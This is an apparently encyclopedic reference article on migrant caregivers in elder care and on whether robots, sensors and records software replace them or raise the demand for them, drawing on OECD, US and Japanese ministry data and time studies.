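# Automation of Elder Care and the Labor Market for Migrant Caregivers

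## Who does paid elder care, and why so many are migrants

Long-term care is help, over months or years, with daily activities that a person can no longer manage alone, such as eating, washing, moving about and using the toilet. Families and friends provide most of it unpaid. In the OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025), a statistical survey of health systems in 38 mostly rich countries, about 60% of older people across 19 of those countries reported receiving only this informal care. Paid workers provide the rest, and a growing share of them are migrant caregivers, meaning people born abroad who give long-term care for pay.

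Demand for paid elder care will almost certainly rise. The OECD expects the share of the population aged 80 and over to grow from 4.9% in 2023 to 9.6% in 2050. Families are also shrinking and more women are taking jobs, which leaves fewer relatives free to help. Governments have responded by recruiting abroad and, especially in Japan, by paying for robots, sensors and software. Whether these technologies replace migrant caregivers or make them more useful depends a good deal on what the work involves and how migrants came to do so much of it.

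### What caregivers do, and where

*The long-term care sector* (Cantalupi, D'Occhio and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Labour Authority, uses an EU definition that divides the work into help with self-care and help with running a household. Self-care covers bathing, dressing, getting in and out of bed, using the toilet, and controlling bladder and bowels, and help with it is hard to postpone. Running a household covers cooking, shopping, cleaning and handling money. This work overlaps with domestic service, and some employers take advantage of that. *Crisis in Care*, a study of Japan and South Korea by the anti-trafficking alliance GAATW, describes a South Korean pilot program that recruited Filipino caregivers in 2024 under job descriptions that mixed care with domestic service. One worker had to look after the employer's child, the in-laws and the family dog.

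Residential homes provide a room and care together, with staff on shift day and night. In the EU they tend to be the larger employers, so a hoist or a network of sensors can serve many residents at once. Home care workers travel to private homes, mostly for very small firms, and are usually alone with the person they help. The OECD found that 70% of older care recipients across 23 countries got their care at home in 2023, up from 66% ten years earlier, although nursing homes still accounted for about half of all spending.

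A live-in caregiver lives with the person they care for and is there most of the day and night. The Straits Times' *Domestic workers helped raise our children* (2026) describes Leizle Menez, a Filipino domestic worker in Singapore who looked after an 83-year-old woman for three years and, towards the end, shared a bedroom with her. One morning in 2008, Menez woke to find that the woman had died in the night, and her employers asked her to wash the body.

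Cost probably explains much of the appeal of live-in care for families. The OECD defines an older person with severe needs as someone who requires 41.25 hours of care a week. Across 22 countries and regions, that much professional home care costs on average 292% of the median older person's income before any public support. Few families can pay this. Hiring a live-in migrant caregiver for a monthly wage costs less. Most live-in arrangements in Europe involve no formal employment contract, according to literature reviewed by Cantalupi and colleagues.

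### How many caregivers, and how many migrants

The OECD's *Long-term care workers*, a chapter of its health survey, counts paid nurses and personal carers in homes and institutions, but not hospitals. In 2023 the average country had 5 of these workers per 100 people aged 65 and over, the same as in 2013. Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. Greece is also among the lowest spenders, and the OECD attributes such differences mostly to how much a country still relies on unpaid relatives for care, so the low Greek figure does not mean that old people there go without help.

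Cantalupi and colleagues put the EU's care workforce at just over 3.2 million people in 2024, or 1.6% of all employment. More than 86% were women and over 40% were aged 50 or older. Their definition is wider than the OECD's because it includes physiotherapists, psychologists and social workers, but narrower because it covers only three industries (nursing homes, other residential care, and social work without accommodation). It therefore probably excludes caregivers employed directly by families, as live-in migrants are. GAATW cites a much larger figure from the International Labour Organization, 381 million care jobs worldwide, but this is of little use for elder care because it also includes care for children and the sick.

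Counts of direct care workers in the United States depend heavily on the definition. KFF's *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026), by a health policy research group, counts 2.3 million aides and nursing assistants who did hands-on care work in 2024, excluding nurses. Generations' *As a Matter of Facts* (2025) gives nearly 5.4 million for what appears to be the same group, using figures from PHI, an organization that studies and campaigns for these workers. PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) reports nearly 3.2 million in home care alone. KFF uses a household survey, counts only each person's main job, and covers only four long-term care industries. Other researchers start from federal labor statistics, and PHI's total includes all care settings.

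Estimates of the number of immigrant care workers depend on the estimate of the total workforce. KFF's 30% share implies about 0.7 million people, while Generations' *Care for America* gives more than 1.3 million, again from PHI. The share varies little, and PHI's *Support Immigrants* (2026) puts it at "more than one in four". Shares are therefore safer than headcounts for comparing countries, provided one checks who counts as a migrant.

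Across 26 European countries, the OECD found, the foreign-born share of long-term care workers rose from 14% in 2014 to 21% in 2024. In Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland and Switzerland it was about four in ten. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026) has a special chapter on labor migration in long-term care, and AusztriaHirek.hu's *Jelentősen csökkent a bevándorlás Ausztriában* (2026), a Hungarian-language news report on the OECD's findings, gives 34% for Austria against an OECD average of 21%. (That average matches the one for the 26 European countries, so it may well describe Europe and not the whole OECD.)

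*Einwanderer in vielen Berufen unverzichtbar*, a news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, says that a third of people in nursing and care occupations in Germany have an "immigration history". *Pflege in der Uckermark* (2026), from the regional newspaper MOZ, says that one care worker in six comes from abroad. Both figures can be right, because the German statistical category "immigration history" includes people born in Germany to two immigrant parents.

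| Place | Migrant share of care workers | Who counts as a migrant | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland | about 40% each | born abroad, aged 20–64 | 2024 | OECD |
| Austria | 34% | born abroad | published November 2026 | AusztriaHirek.hu |
| United States | 30% | naturalized citizens and noncitizens; aides only | 2024 | KFF |
| Germany | about 33% | immigration history, including some people born in Germany | 2025 | Ostfriesen-Zeitung |
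| Germany | about 17% | "from abroad" | published 2026 | MOZ |
| EU (27 countries) | nearly 14% | foreign citizens | 2024 | Cantalupi and colleagues |

The EU figure is low partly because it counts migrants by citizenship, so a Romanian nurse who becomes an Austrian citizen is no longer included. Migrants are also more concentrated in some settings than averages show. Almost a quarter of home-based personal care workers in the EU are foreign citizens. In the United States, KFF found that immigrants held 33% of home care jobs, 25% of jobs in nursing facilities and 23% of those in other residential care. The share by state ranged from zero in Wyoming to 60% in New York.

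### Why migrants do so much of it

Low pay is the first reason so many paid caregivers are migrants, because people with other options take other work. In half of the countries that Cantalupi and colleagues studied, average hourly pay in long-term care is about 80% or less of the average in the rest of the economy. In the United States, 66% of direct care workers earn under $35,000 a year, compared with 31% of other workers. *Elderly Paying the Price for America’s Home Care Workers Leaving* (Tanner, 2026) reports a Brookings Institution analysis in which fewer than half of direct care workers were still in long-term care a year later. Those who left home care for another industry gained nearly $3 an hour.

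The work is also hard on the body and on private life. Non-fatal accidents are 74% more likely in European residential care than in the economy as a whole. Migrants disproportionately cover nights and weekends; foreign citizens in European care-related jobs are around 20% more likely than their national colleagues to work on Saturdays. Personal care work is also easy to enter. Greece, Iceland, the United Kingdom and the United States set no qualification requirement for it, whereas foreign-trained nurses often wait a long time to be recognized as nurses. Newcomers whose diplomas are not yet recognized can still find work as aides.

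Plenty of manufacturing jobs were once badly paid and exhausting too, and companies moved many of them to poorer countries. But elder care has to happen where the old person lives, so an employer who wants cheaper labor must bring the worker there.

The main reason care providers don't raise wages enough to attract local workers is that they don't set the price of care. Public sources cover four out of five dollars spent on long-term care in OECD countries, and Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, covers nearly 70% of US home care spending. If the public rate doesn't rise, a provider that raises wages has to find the money elsewhere. In New Zealand, a legal settlement on equal pay for women forced care wages up. Home care providers limited the supply of services to absorb the increase, according to the OECD, so some older people got less care.

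Poor conditions create vacancies in care work, but for migrants to fill them, they must already be present or the wage gap with home must be wide enough to draw them in. Bulgarian care workers earn about 64% of what other Bulgarians earn per hour, yet very few care workers are foreign-born in many Central and Eastern European countries. Caregivers leave that region for Austria and Germany, where the same work pays far more. In the United States, the immigrant share of a state's care workforce closely tracks the immigrant share of its whole workforce.

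### Why care keeps getting relatively more expensive

The economist William Baumol described the underlying mechanism in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour, a caregiver can properly look after one person in that hour, and each is paid $20. A lamp then costs $2 in labor, and an hour of care costs as much as 10 lamps. If better machinery raises the factory worker's output to 20 lamps an hour and the wage to $40, a lamp still costs $2. The care home has to raise its pay to close to $40 as well, or its staff will leave for factory jobs, but each caregiver still looks after one person an hour. An hour of care now costs about as much as 20 lamps, even though caregivers are no less efficient than before.

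The OECD calls productivity gains in long-term care "difficult to achieve in such a labour-intensive sector" and projects that spending on it will grow 2.6% a year until 2050. Whoever pays for elder care can accept the rising cost, ration care, or let caregivers' wages fall behind wages in other sectors. If wages fall behind, locals avoid the jobs. Employers can fill these vacancies by recruiting migrants, who may compare the wage with pay in their home country rather than with pay in other local jobs.

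But Baumol's argument depends on technology not reducing the hours of care each person needs. A machine that reduced those hours would weaken the argument.

### Machines, and how to tell what they do to jobs

Japan's health ministry defines a robot as a machine system that senses, judges and acts. It calls a care device a "care robot" if the device uses such technology to support a person's independence or lighten a caregiver's load. The category is broader than the word "robot" suggests and includes bed sensors and monitoring systems. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary by Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center of a 2026 study of Japanese nursing homes, sorts the common devices into three groups. Transfer aids lift people from bed to wheelchair, mobility robots help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and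 monitoring and communication systems include sensors that alert staff when someone has left the bed or fallen. AI software is a looser category of programs that never touch a resident, including those that draft care records from speech, plan shifts or find worrying patterns in sensor data.

A machine substitutes for a group of workers if its spread lowers demand for them, and complements them if it raises demand. One device can do both. A night sensor that lets one caregiver watch two corridors removes a night shift, but if the saving allows the home to open a closed wing, the sensor also adds day shifts. Researchers can't determine the net effect from the device's specifications, so they have to look at what happens to staffing.

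Looking is harder than it sounds. Care homes that buy robots may be richer or better managed than homes that do not, and would perhaps have hired more people anyway. Economists often deal with this by means of an instrumental variable: an outside influence that pushes some people towards a choice for reasons unrelated to the result. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether cycling to work makes people fitter. Comparing cyclists with drivers will not do, because fit people are likelier to cycle in the first place. But if the city builds a bike lane along some streets and not others, for reasons of road width, people near the lane will cycle more whatever their fitness. Any difference in fitness between the two sets of streets then reflects the cycling, provided that the lane affects fitness in no other way. (If it also attracts joggers, the method fails.)

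From 2015, Japan's central government gave prefectures money to help care homes buy robots. The prefectures introduced their subsidies at different times and with different generosity, so comparing them can help show what effect the robots had. If a prefecture also helped its care homes recruit staff, the effects of the two policies would be hard to separate.

Even a perfect comparison of total staffing would not show the effect on migrants. Imagine a home with 40 caregivers, ten of them born abroad. It installs hoists, and fewer of the older local staff leave with bad backs. The home grows to 42 caregivers but now needs only eight from abroad. A machine can therefore complement caregivers as a whole but substitute for migrants, reducing the openings for them.

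## When machines reduce the demand for migrant caregivers, and when they raise it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why the same machine can lower or raise the demand for workers by treating a job as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine could do. A caregiver's tasks might include lifting, washing, checking on sleepers at night, writing records and calming someone who is frightened. Few machines can do all of these, so the effect on demand for caregivers depends a lot on what happens to the tasks that remain.

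### The task model

In this model, an employer uses a machine for a task if it costs less than a worker doing the same amount of work. Suppose an aide earns $20 an hour and can make four night checks an hour, so each check costs $5. The employer will install a bed sensor that does the same job for $3 a check, but not one that costs $6 a check. If aides become scarce and their wage rises to $28, a check by an aide costs $7, and the employer will install a sensor that costs $6 a check.

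When a sensor takes over night checks, the aide loses those hours of work. This is the displacement effect. But the care home now spends less on each resident and may be able to take in more people, who will also need washing and feeding. This productivity effect raises the demand for workers. Machines also create new tasks, since somebody has to answer the sensor's alarms and work out what a run of bad nights means. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labor. They attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

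Machines that save little money can be worse for workers than machines that save a lot. If the sensor costs $4.90 a check and an aide costs $5, the home saves ten cents, which won't pay for much expansion, and the aide loses as many hours as with a cheaper sensor. In the model from *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), displacement outweighs the productivity effect whenever the cost saving falls below a certain threshold.

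The productivity effect may also be weaker in elder care than elsewhere. A factory that cuts its costs can cut its prices and sell more. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, points out that Japan's government fixes the price of nursing home care, so homes there compete on location, convenience and perceived quality. The homes they studied are nonprofits by law, so any money saved can't go to shareholders, and some of it probably pays for more care. The paper concludes that the effect on a home's total employment is ambiguous in theory.

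### Aging as a cause of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that aging itself leads employers to automate. Manual production work relies on people who are not yet old. As these workers become scarcer, their wages rise, and machines like the $6 sensor that were too expensive become worth buying.

To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared robot use in 60 countries. They measured aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 (partly a forecast) in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. Countries where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere added 1.6 more industrial robots per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2014, when the average increase was about 3. Aging alone explained about 35% of the variation between countries. Causation could run the other way, because new technology may affect migration and therefore a country's age structure. To address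 this, they used birth rates from 1950 to 1985 as an instrumental variable for aging, and the results were very similar.

This evidence comes from factories, though. The data cover only industrial robots and exclude Japan, because its robot counts are not comparable over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo say that automation in services does not explain their result. Eggleston and colleagues hypothesize that the argument also applies to nursing homes. Because care also requires strength and stamina, they expect it to automate sooner in old societies than in young ones. But fewer care tasks suit machines, so they expect care to automate later than manufacturing. They expect nursing homes to automate heavy lifting first.

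If that is right, aging increases both the need for caregivers and the use of machines. Countries with many care robots could also have many migrant caregivers, even if each robot led its owner to hire fewer migrants. Comparing countries will therefore not show whether the two are substitutes.

Nancy Folbre, an economist who studies care work, considered the two responses, immigration and automation, side by side in *Nursebots to the rescue* (2006), along with the quality of care. Folbre was still worried about quality in *The Carebot Conundrum* (2018), a short post about a robot called Zora in French nursing homes. Folbre was "so much in favor of good care technology" but thought the risk of bad technology was growing. Any count of labor savings should include only hours saved without making care worse. If a talking robot replaces an hour of an aide's company and the resident is lonelier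 for it, the home has saved that hour by giving less care.

### A formula for the hours left over

The task model can be applied to migrants with some simple accounting, which is original to this reference and has no published estimates behind it. Let *a* be the net labor saving, meaning the share of care hours that machines save after subtracting the time people spend running, cleaning and supervising them. Let *H* be the care hours demanded, and *N* the hours that domestic workers supply. Both may change as *a* changes. The residual demand for migrants, *M*, is whatever remains:

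M = H(a)(1 − a) − N(a)

Suppose a home needs 1,000 hours of care a week, of which non-migrant staff work 800 and migrants work 200. If machines save 10% of the hours and nothing else changes, the non-migrant staff still work 800 hours, and the hours left for migrants fall by half, from 200 to 100.

The effect of a little more labor saving is the derivative of this expression:

dM/da = (1 − a)H′(a) − H(a) − N′(a)

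Demand for migrants therefore rises with *a* only if

(1 − a)H′(a) > H(a) + N′(a)

*H*(*a*), on the right, is the direct loss of work, which in the home above is 10 hours a week for each extra percentage point of saving. *N*′(*a*) is the extra time domestic workers put in because the machines make the job more bearable. On the left, *H*′(*a*) is the growth in care demanded as the home opens more beds or gives each resident more time. The factor (1 − *a*) accounts for the machines' share of the new care.

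If domestic supply stays the same, machines raise the demand for migrant caregivers only when the demand for care grows enough to more than offset the hours the machines save. If machines save 10% of the hours needed for a given amount of care, demand for care must grow by more than about 11%, since 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11. A home that uses every saved hour to give its residents extra care needs the same number of migrants as before.

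Better retention of domestic staff, for instance because hoists spare their backs, makes the condition harder to meet. If domestic supply in the same home rises by 5%, from 800 hours to 840, the migrants' share falls from 100 hours to 60. The effect is more than hypothetical, since Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier for Japanese nursing homes to keep staff. (*N*′ could also be negative, if domestic workers dislike the machines and leave.)

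Machines may also help homes keep their migrant staff. A home that loses fewer migrants each year recruits fewer from abroad, even though it employs as many as before. So a fall in new arrivals would not prove that machines had replaced workers.

### Japan's projected shortage in 2040

*第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, a July 2024 notice on staffing needs from Japan's health ministry, projects that the country will need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million it had in fiscal 2022. The ministry added up estimates that prefectures based on the amount of care municipalities plan to provide. It was still using the projection in June 2026, in its slides on care technology policy, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について*.

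The formula can use the number of workers instead of hours if average hours per worker don't change. Each percentage point of net labor saving then reduces the number of workers needed by about 27,000, or nearly 5% of the gap.

| Scenario for 2040 | Workers needed | Workers available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labor saving | 2.72 million | 2.15 million | 570,000 |
| 10% saving | 2.45 million | 2.15 million | about 298,000 |
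| 10% saving, domestic supply up 5% | 2.45 million | 2.26 million | about 190,000 |
| 21% saving | 2.15 million | 2.15 million | about zero |
| 10% saving, care demanded up 11% | 2.72 million | 2.15 million | about 570,000 |

The ministry aims for a 20% gain in efficiency, measured in working time, by 2040. By this calculation, that would leave a gap of only about 26,000 workers. However, in the same slides, the ministry proposes using the time saved for direct care, training, paid leave and shorter overtime. These are reasonable aims in a badly paid and exhausting occupation, but hours used this way don't reduce the need for recruits. Shorter overtime even increases the number of workers needed, because each works fewer hours.

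In this example, *N* stands for the 2.15 million people who were working in Japanese care in 2022, including foreigners, and *M* stands for additional workers from anywhere. The gap of 570,000 is therefore not a forecast of how many migrants Japan will need. The ministry lists five ways to find the additional workers: higher pay, recruitment from a wider range of people, better retention and productivity (a heading that includes technology), a better image for the occupation, and foreign staff.

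The 2.15 million figure is the 2022 headcount, not a forecast of supply. The calculation holds it constant for 18 years while the working-age population shrinks. The health ministry has since reported that the care workforce fell by 29,000 to about 2.126 million in fiscal 2023, the first decline since long-term care insurance began in 2000. From that starting point, the gap is 594,000, and closing it takes a labor saving of nearly 22%.

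Mie prefecture (2025) forecasts both the supply of care workers and the need for them. It had 32,584 care workers in 2022 and expects to have 30,791 in 2040, when it will need 36,397. The expected shortage is 5,606 workers, nearly 50% more than the 3,813 it would be if the workforce stayed at its 2022 size. If the whole country lost workers at Mie's rate, the gap would be about 690,000, and a 10% saving would still leave more than 400,000 posts to fill. This is only an illustration, since Mie is one of 47 prefectures, but it suggests that assuming a constant workforce probably understates the national gap.

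The forecast of need is uncertain too. The ministry's previous projection, *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, put the 2040 requirement at 2.80 million workers. The later revision lowered it by 80,000, as much as a 3% labor saving would. Counting full-time equivalents instead of heads makes less difference. The requirement is then 2.06 million, against 1.63 million in 2022, and closing the gap would still take a labor saving of about 21%.

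### Unmet need

Machines are most likely to increase demand for migrant caregivers where many people go without care because there are too few staff. The projection for 2040 may miss some of these people because it counts the services that municipalities plan to provide, not everything people would use.

Japan shows signs of unmet need. Eggleston and colleagues report average occupancy rates of about 97% for homes where residents usually stay for life and 90% for those offering a few months of rehabilitation. But full homes can't admit more people without more rooms, so the labor saved there would go into more time for each resident.

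*The Immigrants' Goodbye*, a Revaluing Care essay on the American care workforce, cites research comparing US regions, which found that nursing homes had higher staffing levels and better care where more immigrant nursing assistants were available. This suggests that homes had wanted more assistants than they could hire, since otherwise the immigrants would mostly have replaced other staff. Homes might well use hours saved by machines to provide more care too, instead of cutting staff. That would protect the migrants already working there, but demand for migrants would rise only if the machines created more work than they saved.

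Machines can raise demand for migrant caregivers when a shortage of one kind of worker limits how many residents a home can take. For example, night sensors can let a home reopen a wing that it had closed for lack of night staff. Japan's assisted-living homes must normally have one full-time care worker or nurse for every three residents, so a home that reopens 20 beds has to hire about seven people. If few local people want the jobs, most of them may go to migrants.

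### Visa limits

*M* is the amount of migrant labor that employers want, but a visa quota may allow them less. Suppose Japan admitted at most 150,000 additional caregivers by 2040, and employers wanted migrants to fill the whole gap of 570,000. A 10% labor saving would reduce the gap to 298,000. That is still above the quota, so the same number of migrants would come and the machines would only reduce the number of vacancies. Fewer migrants would come only if the labor saving exceeded about 15%.

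The quota in this example is invented, though Japan does limit the numbers on its main visa for migrant caregivers. A real quota may also change. If a government sets a lower limit because it expects large savings from robots, migrants lose openings before any home has installed a machine, even if the savings never come.

### Indivisible shifts

Machines tend to save minutes of work, but homes schedule staff by the shift. *省力化投資促進プラン* (2025), the health ministry's plan for labor-saving investment, summarizes trials in which monitoring devices saved each night worker about 17 minutes. At that rate, a home with ten-hour night shifts would need about 35 people on duty at once to save one whole shift. A home with two people on duty at night still needs both, though their shift is slightly calmer.

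Homes therefore save on wages in steps, when a device lets one person do what used to take two. The ministry describes homes where two workers had moved each resident to and from the toilet, spending 8.6 minutes each. With a lift, one worker did it in 8.2 minutes, though the sample was only five residents. Almost all of the saving came from freeing the second worker for other tasks, so a home that buys the lift and still sends two people saves almost nothing. The formula probably overstates how many openings disappear when *a* changes slightly, and it may understate the number when a change removes a whole post.

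### Who does which tasks

In the formula, domestic workers fill the required hours first and migrants fill the rest, so all the hours that machines save come out of the migrants' hours. This is realistic only if domestic workers can and will do the work that migrants were doing, but migrants were often hired because domestic workers wouldn't do it.

Suppose that in the home with 1,000 hours of care, migrants work 200 hours, all at night, and local staff refuse night work. Sensors that save 50 night hours reduce the migrants' work by a quarter. Software that saves 50 hours of record-keeping, which the local staff do in the daytime, does not reduce the migrants' work at all, although it saves just as much labor. If poor written Japanese keeps migrants out of certain posts, software that turns speech into a usable record could even open those posts to them.

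## Which care tasks machines can do, and how much time they save

The net labor saving, *a* in the formula above, is an average over all the hours caregivers work. A machine that halves the time for one task will hardly change *a* if the task takes ten minutes a day, so any estimate has to start from how long caregivers spend on each task.

### Where a shift goes

In March 2026, Japan's health ministry reported on a trial of speech-to-text software in two nursing homes. Before the software was introduced, 18 staff members logged their own work for five days, and the ministry scaled the results to an eight-hour day.

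| Task | Minutes | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Toileting | 54 | 11% |
| Lifting, moving and turning residents | 24 | 5% |
| Talking with residents, helping them get up and go to bed | 62 | 13% |
| Other direct care | 80 | 17% |
| Rounds and walking between rooms | 9 | 2% |
| Records, documents and liaison with colleagues | 43 | 9% |
| Care planning and handling devices | 5 | 1% |
| Other indirect work | 78 | 16% |
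| Breaks | 46 | 10% |
| Spare, miscellaneous and unrecorded time | 80 | 17% |

The ministry did not count meals, baths or laundry separately. Meals and baths presumably fall under other direct care, and laundry under other indirect work.

Lifting and toileting together took 78 minutes, or 16% of the day, and are among the most physically demanding tasks. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 115 South Korean nursing home workers, who rated moving and transferring residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. Because the most exhausting work is not the most time-consuming, a machine can greatly relieve caregivers and still save few hours.

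Staff spent more than half of the day on things other than direct care. The trade publication McKnight's reports a similar result from seven Canadian nursing homes, where researchers watched nurses and aides for two months. *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes*, a time-and-motion study, found that direct care took 31% of the time and documentation only 3%. The Japanese figure for records is higher, at 9%, partly because it includes communication between colleagues. Software that writes records could save much less time in the Australian homes.

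The Australian caregivers were also talking for 59% of the time. All the other categories add up to 79%, so for at least 38% of the time they must have been talking while doing something else. Caregivers chat with residents while washing them, for example. If a machine takes over the washing, residents lose that conversation unless somebody makes time for it.

### What homes buy, and what they keep using

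The Care Work Foundation began asking about robots in its annual survey of Japanese care employers in 2016. Using its data, Eggleston and colleagues report that 17.6% of nursing homes had at least one care robot that year, and that 26% of the 857 homes in their 2017 sample did. Monitoring systems were the most common (14.9% of homes), followed by transfer aids (7.7%), mobility robots (5.3%) and communication robots (2.8%).

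The latest national figures, for September to November 2025, come from a different survey by the health ministry. It covers nursing homes and several other kinds of residential and overnight care, so it does not continue the older series. Monitoring devices were in 47.2% of these facilities, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022.

| Device | Residential services with it, 2025 | Median price | Price in hours of care work | Buyers who no longer use it |
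|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records software and similar systems | 56.4% | ¥2.5 million (whole system) | 2,590 | 0.3% |
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | ¥150,000 | 155 | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | ¥2.67 million | 2,760 | 2.7% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | ¥474,000 | 490 | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | ¥500,000 | 520 | 11.8% |
| Communication robots | 2.9% | ¥250,000 | 260 | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | ¥330,000 | 340 | 12.8% |

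The prices and the last column cover every kind of care provider that bought the device, not only residential ones. The hours are a rough measure based on the average care worker's pay of ¥965 an hour in 2017, and would probably be lower at today's wages.

About 90% of long-stay nursing homes had some kind of technology in 2025, counting records software and staff intercoms. Because the figure includes these, comparing it with the 26% from 2017 would greatly exaggerate the spread of robots. The use of monitoring technology has clearly grown, but communication robots were about as rare in 2025 as in 2017, and nearly a fifth of their buyers had put them away.

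Machines are much scarcer in home care. Only 3.1% of the home-visit services in the ministry's survey had monitoring devices, and 2.4% had transfer aids. Fukuoka prefecture surveyed all its care providers in late 2025. Of those that responded, 18.6% had care robots and another 8.9% were partway through introducing them. Only 17% responded, though, and providers with robots may well have been more likely to do so.

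### Lifting, bathing and toileting

A hoist raises a resident in a sling so that a caregiver can move them from bed to wheelchair. The caregiver still has to fit the sling, work the controls and guide the resident down. An exoskeleton is a frame that the caregiver wears, whose motors, springs or air-driven artificial muscles take some of the strain off the back and hips.

A lift saves staff time mainly by freeing a second caregiver, as in the ministry's small toilet-lift trial, where staff time per trip fell by 52%. Exoskeletons probably save much less, because the wearer still performs the whole lift and has to put the device on first.

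Managers like both kinds of device, mostly for reasons other than saving time. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers. About 86% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce strain such as pain, and 88% said the same of the other kind. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 84% of providers with transfer aids reported a lighter load on staff, but only 39% reported more efficient work. These are opinions, but they fit the time study, since lifting hurts a lot but doesn't take long. They may also help explain why so many buyers gave up on the devices, because lifting by hand is quicker when the hoist is at the other end of the corridor.

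Bathing aids include chairs that lower a resident into the tub and showers that staff can wheel to the bed. The caregiver still undresses and dries the resident, and usually does some of the washing. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen 2026), an article on a Chinese state news portal, describes a mobile shower in a care home in Wuzhen. The home's manager says that bathing a bedridden resident used to take two caregivers and now takes one. This is plausible, but the article is promotional and gives no timings. The low dropout rate for bathing aids in Japan suggests that they are useful there too, although homes would also be reluctant to abandon a machine that cost them ¥2.7 million.

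Most toileting devices on sale are sensors. Some use ultrasound to estimate how full the bladder is, and others detect when a diaper needs changing. The caregiver still does the changing, so the sensors can save time only by reducing premature trips to the toilet and checks on dry diapers. Even this saving is uncertain. When the health ministry tested night monitoring devices, diaper checks rose from 0.5 to 0.8 a night. Some staff went in more often because they could see at any moment how a resident was doing.

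### Night monitoring

A typical monitoring device is a sensor under the mattress that picks up movement, breathing and pulse. A screen at the staff desk shows who is asleep, awake or out of bed. Newer systems add cameras and AI software that detects when a resident falls or starts to get up. The caregiver no longer has to open every door on a fixed schedule, but still has to judge each alarm and go to the resident.

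This is by far the best-measured technology in elder care. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the ministry ran time studies in 152 facilities before and after they added monitoring devices, and compared the time that night staff spent on direct care and rounds. The results varied enormously:

| Change in time spent on direct care and rounds | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| No cut, or an increase | 30.3% |
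| Cut of up to 10% | 27.6% |
| Cut of 11–20% | 17.1% |
| Cut of 21–30% | 7.9% |
| Cut of 31% or more | 17.1% |

The median facility therefore cut this time by less than 10%. Where the ministry gives minutes, direct care and rounds took roughly 150 to 220 minutes of a ten-hour night, so a 10% cut would save 15 to 22 minutes. This estimate is close to the saving of 17 minutes per night worker in the ministry's labor-saving plan, but it does not subtract the time staff spent looking at the screens.

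Facilities that added more sensors did not reliably save more time, which suggests that the sensors themselves did not cause the savings. Among the 30 facilities that added monitoring to more than 30% of their beds, 43% saved no time or needed more, compared with 26% of those that added it to 10% or less. Reorganizing night work probably matters more than the number of sensors. A quarter of the providers using monitoring devices in 2025 had not changed their rounds, and only 3.3% had reduced night staff.

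The ministry estimates that staff in rehabilitation homes with full sensor coverage spend a third less time on rounds than staff in homes with none. In its latest tests, scheduled room visits fell from 7.3 to 4.0 a night. But rounds are a small part of the job, and sensors also create some work. One home told the ministry that certain residents set off the alarm so often that staff had to keep going back. Another found that its AI cameras mostly detected falls after they had happened, and asked a manufacturer to develop one that would detect a resident starting to get up.

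By the ministry's most optimistic figure, a night worker can look after about 1.27 times as many residents when every bed has a sensor. That is the average for eight nursing homes, which ranged from 0.75 to 1.88. The three homes from fiscal 2023 averaged 1.61, and the five from fiscal 2024 only 1.06. In most of these homes a second caregiver stood by to help when calls overlapped, although the ministry counted that time. The ministry had also hoped for savings in small group homes for people with dementia, but seven of the eight missed the target. Their residents had become frailer and needed more care.

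Reducing night staff can make care worse. In a separate trial, an assisted-living home in Kawasaki cut its night staff from two to one. Residents felt sorry for the remaining caregiver, and more of them fell after getting up without ringing for help. The home thought the falls might be connected to this sympathy. If they were, the hours saved by the staff cut should not count towards *a*.

### Records

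A caregiver wearing a headset can dictate "ate half her lunch, drank 200 milliliters" while clearing the table, and speech-to-text software enters this in the resident's record. The caregiver has to check the entry and correct any transcription errors.

In the ministry's trial of this software, the time spent on records, documents and liaison fell by about a quarter, from 42.5 minutes a day to 31.4 after two to three months. Setting up and using devices took 1.4 minutes a day before the trial, 4.3 in the first month and 1.5 later, so learning to use them seems to have added time only briefly.

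Caregivers did not spend the 11 minutes on direct care, which took 219.3 minutes before the trial and 218.8 at the end. Care planning grew by 6.5 minutes and other indirect work by nearly 13, and indirect work as a whole rose by 6 minutes. Breaks also grew by 11 minutes. With only 15 to 18 people in the sample, much of this may be chance. Managers at both homes nevertheless believed that staff were spending more time with residents. Caregivers who no longer look down at a tablet may pay more attention to residents in the same number of minutes, which a time study would miss.

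Staff complained that the headsets were unpleasant in summer and that the program sometimes cut people off mid-sentence. Some still found typing quicker.

### Medicines, company and chores

A medication dispenser releases presorted doses at set times and sounds an alarm if nobody takes them. Someone still has to fill it, and in a nursing home, staff would normally watch the resident swallow the medication. The case for dispensers is stronger in home care, where one might replace a short visit. The ministry's surveys and time studies do not list dispensers separately, so they do not measure how much time dispensers save.

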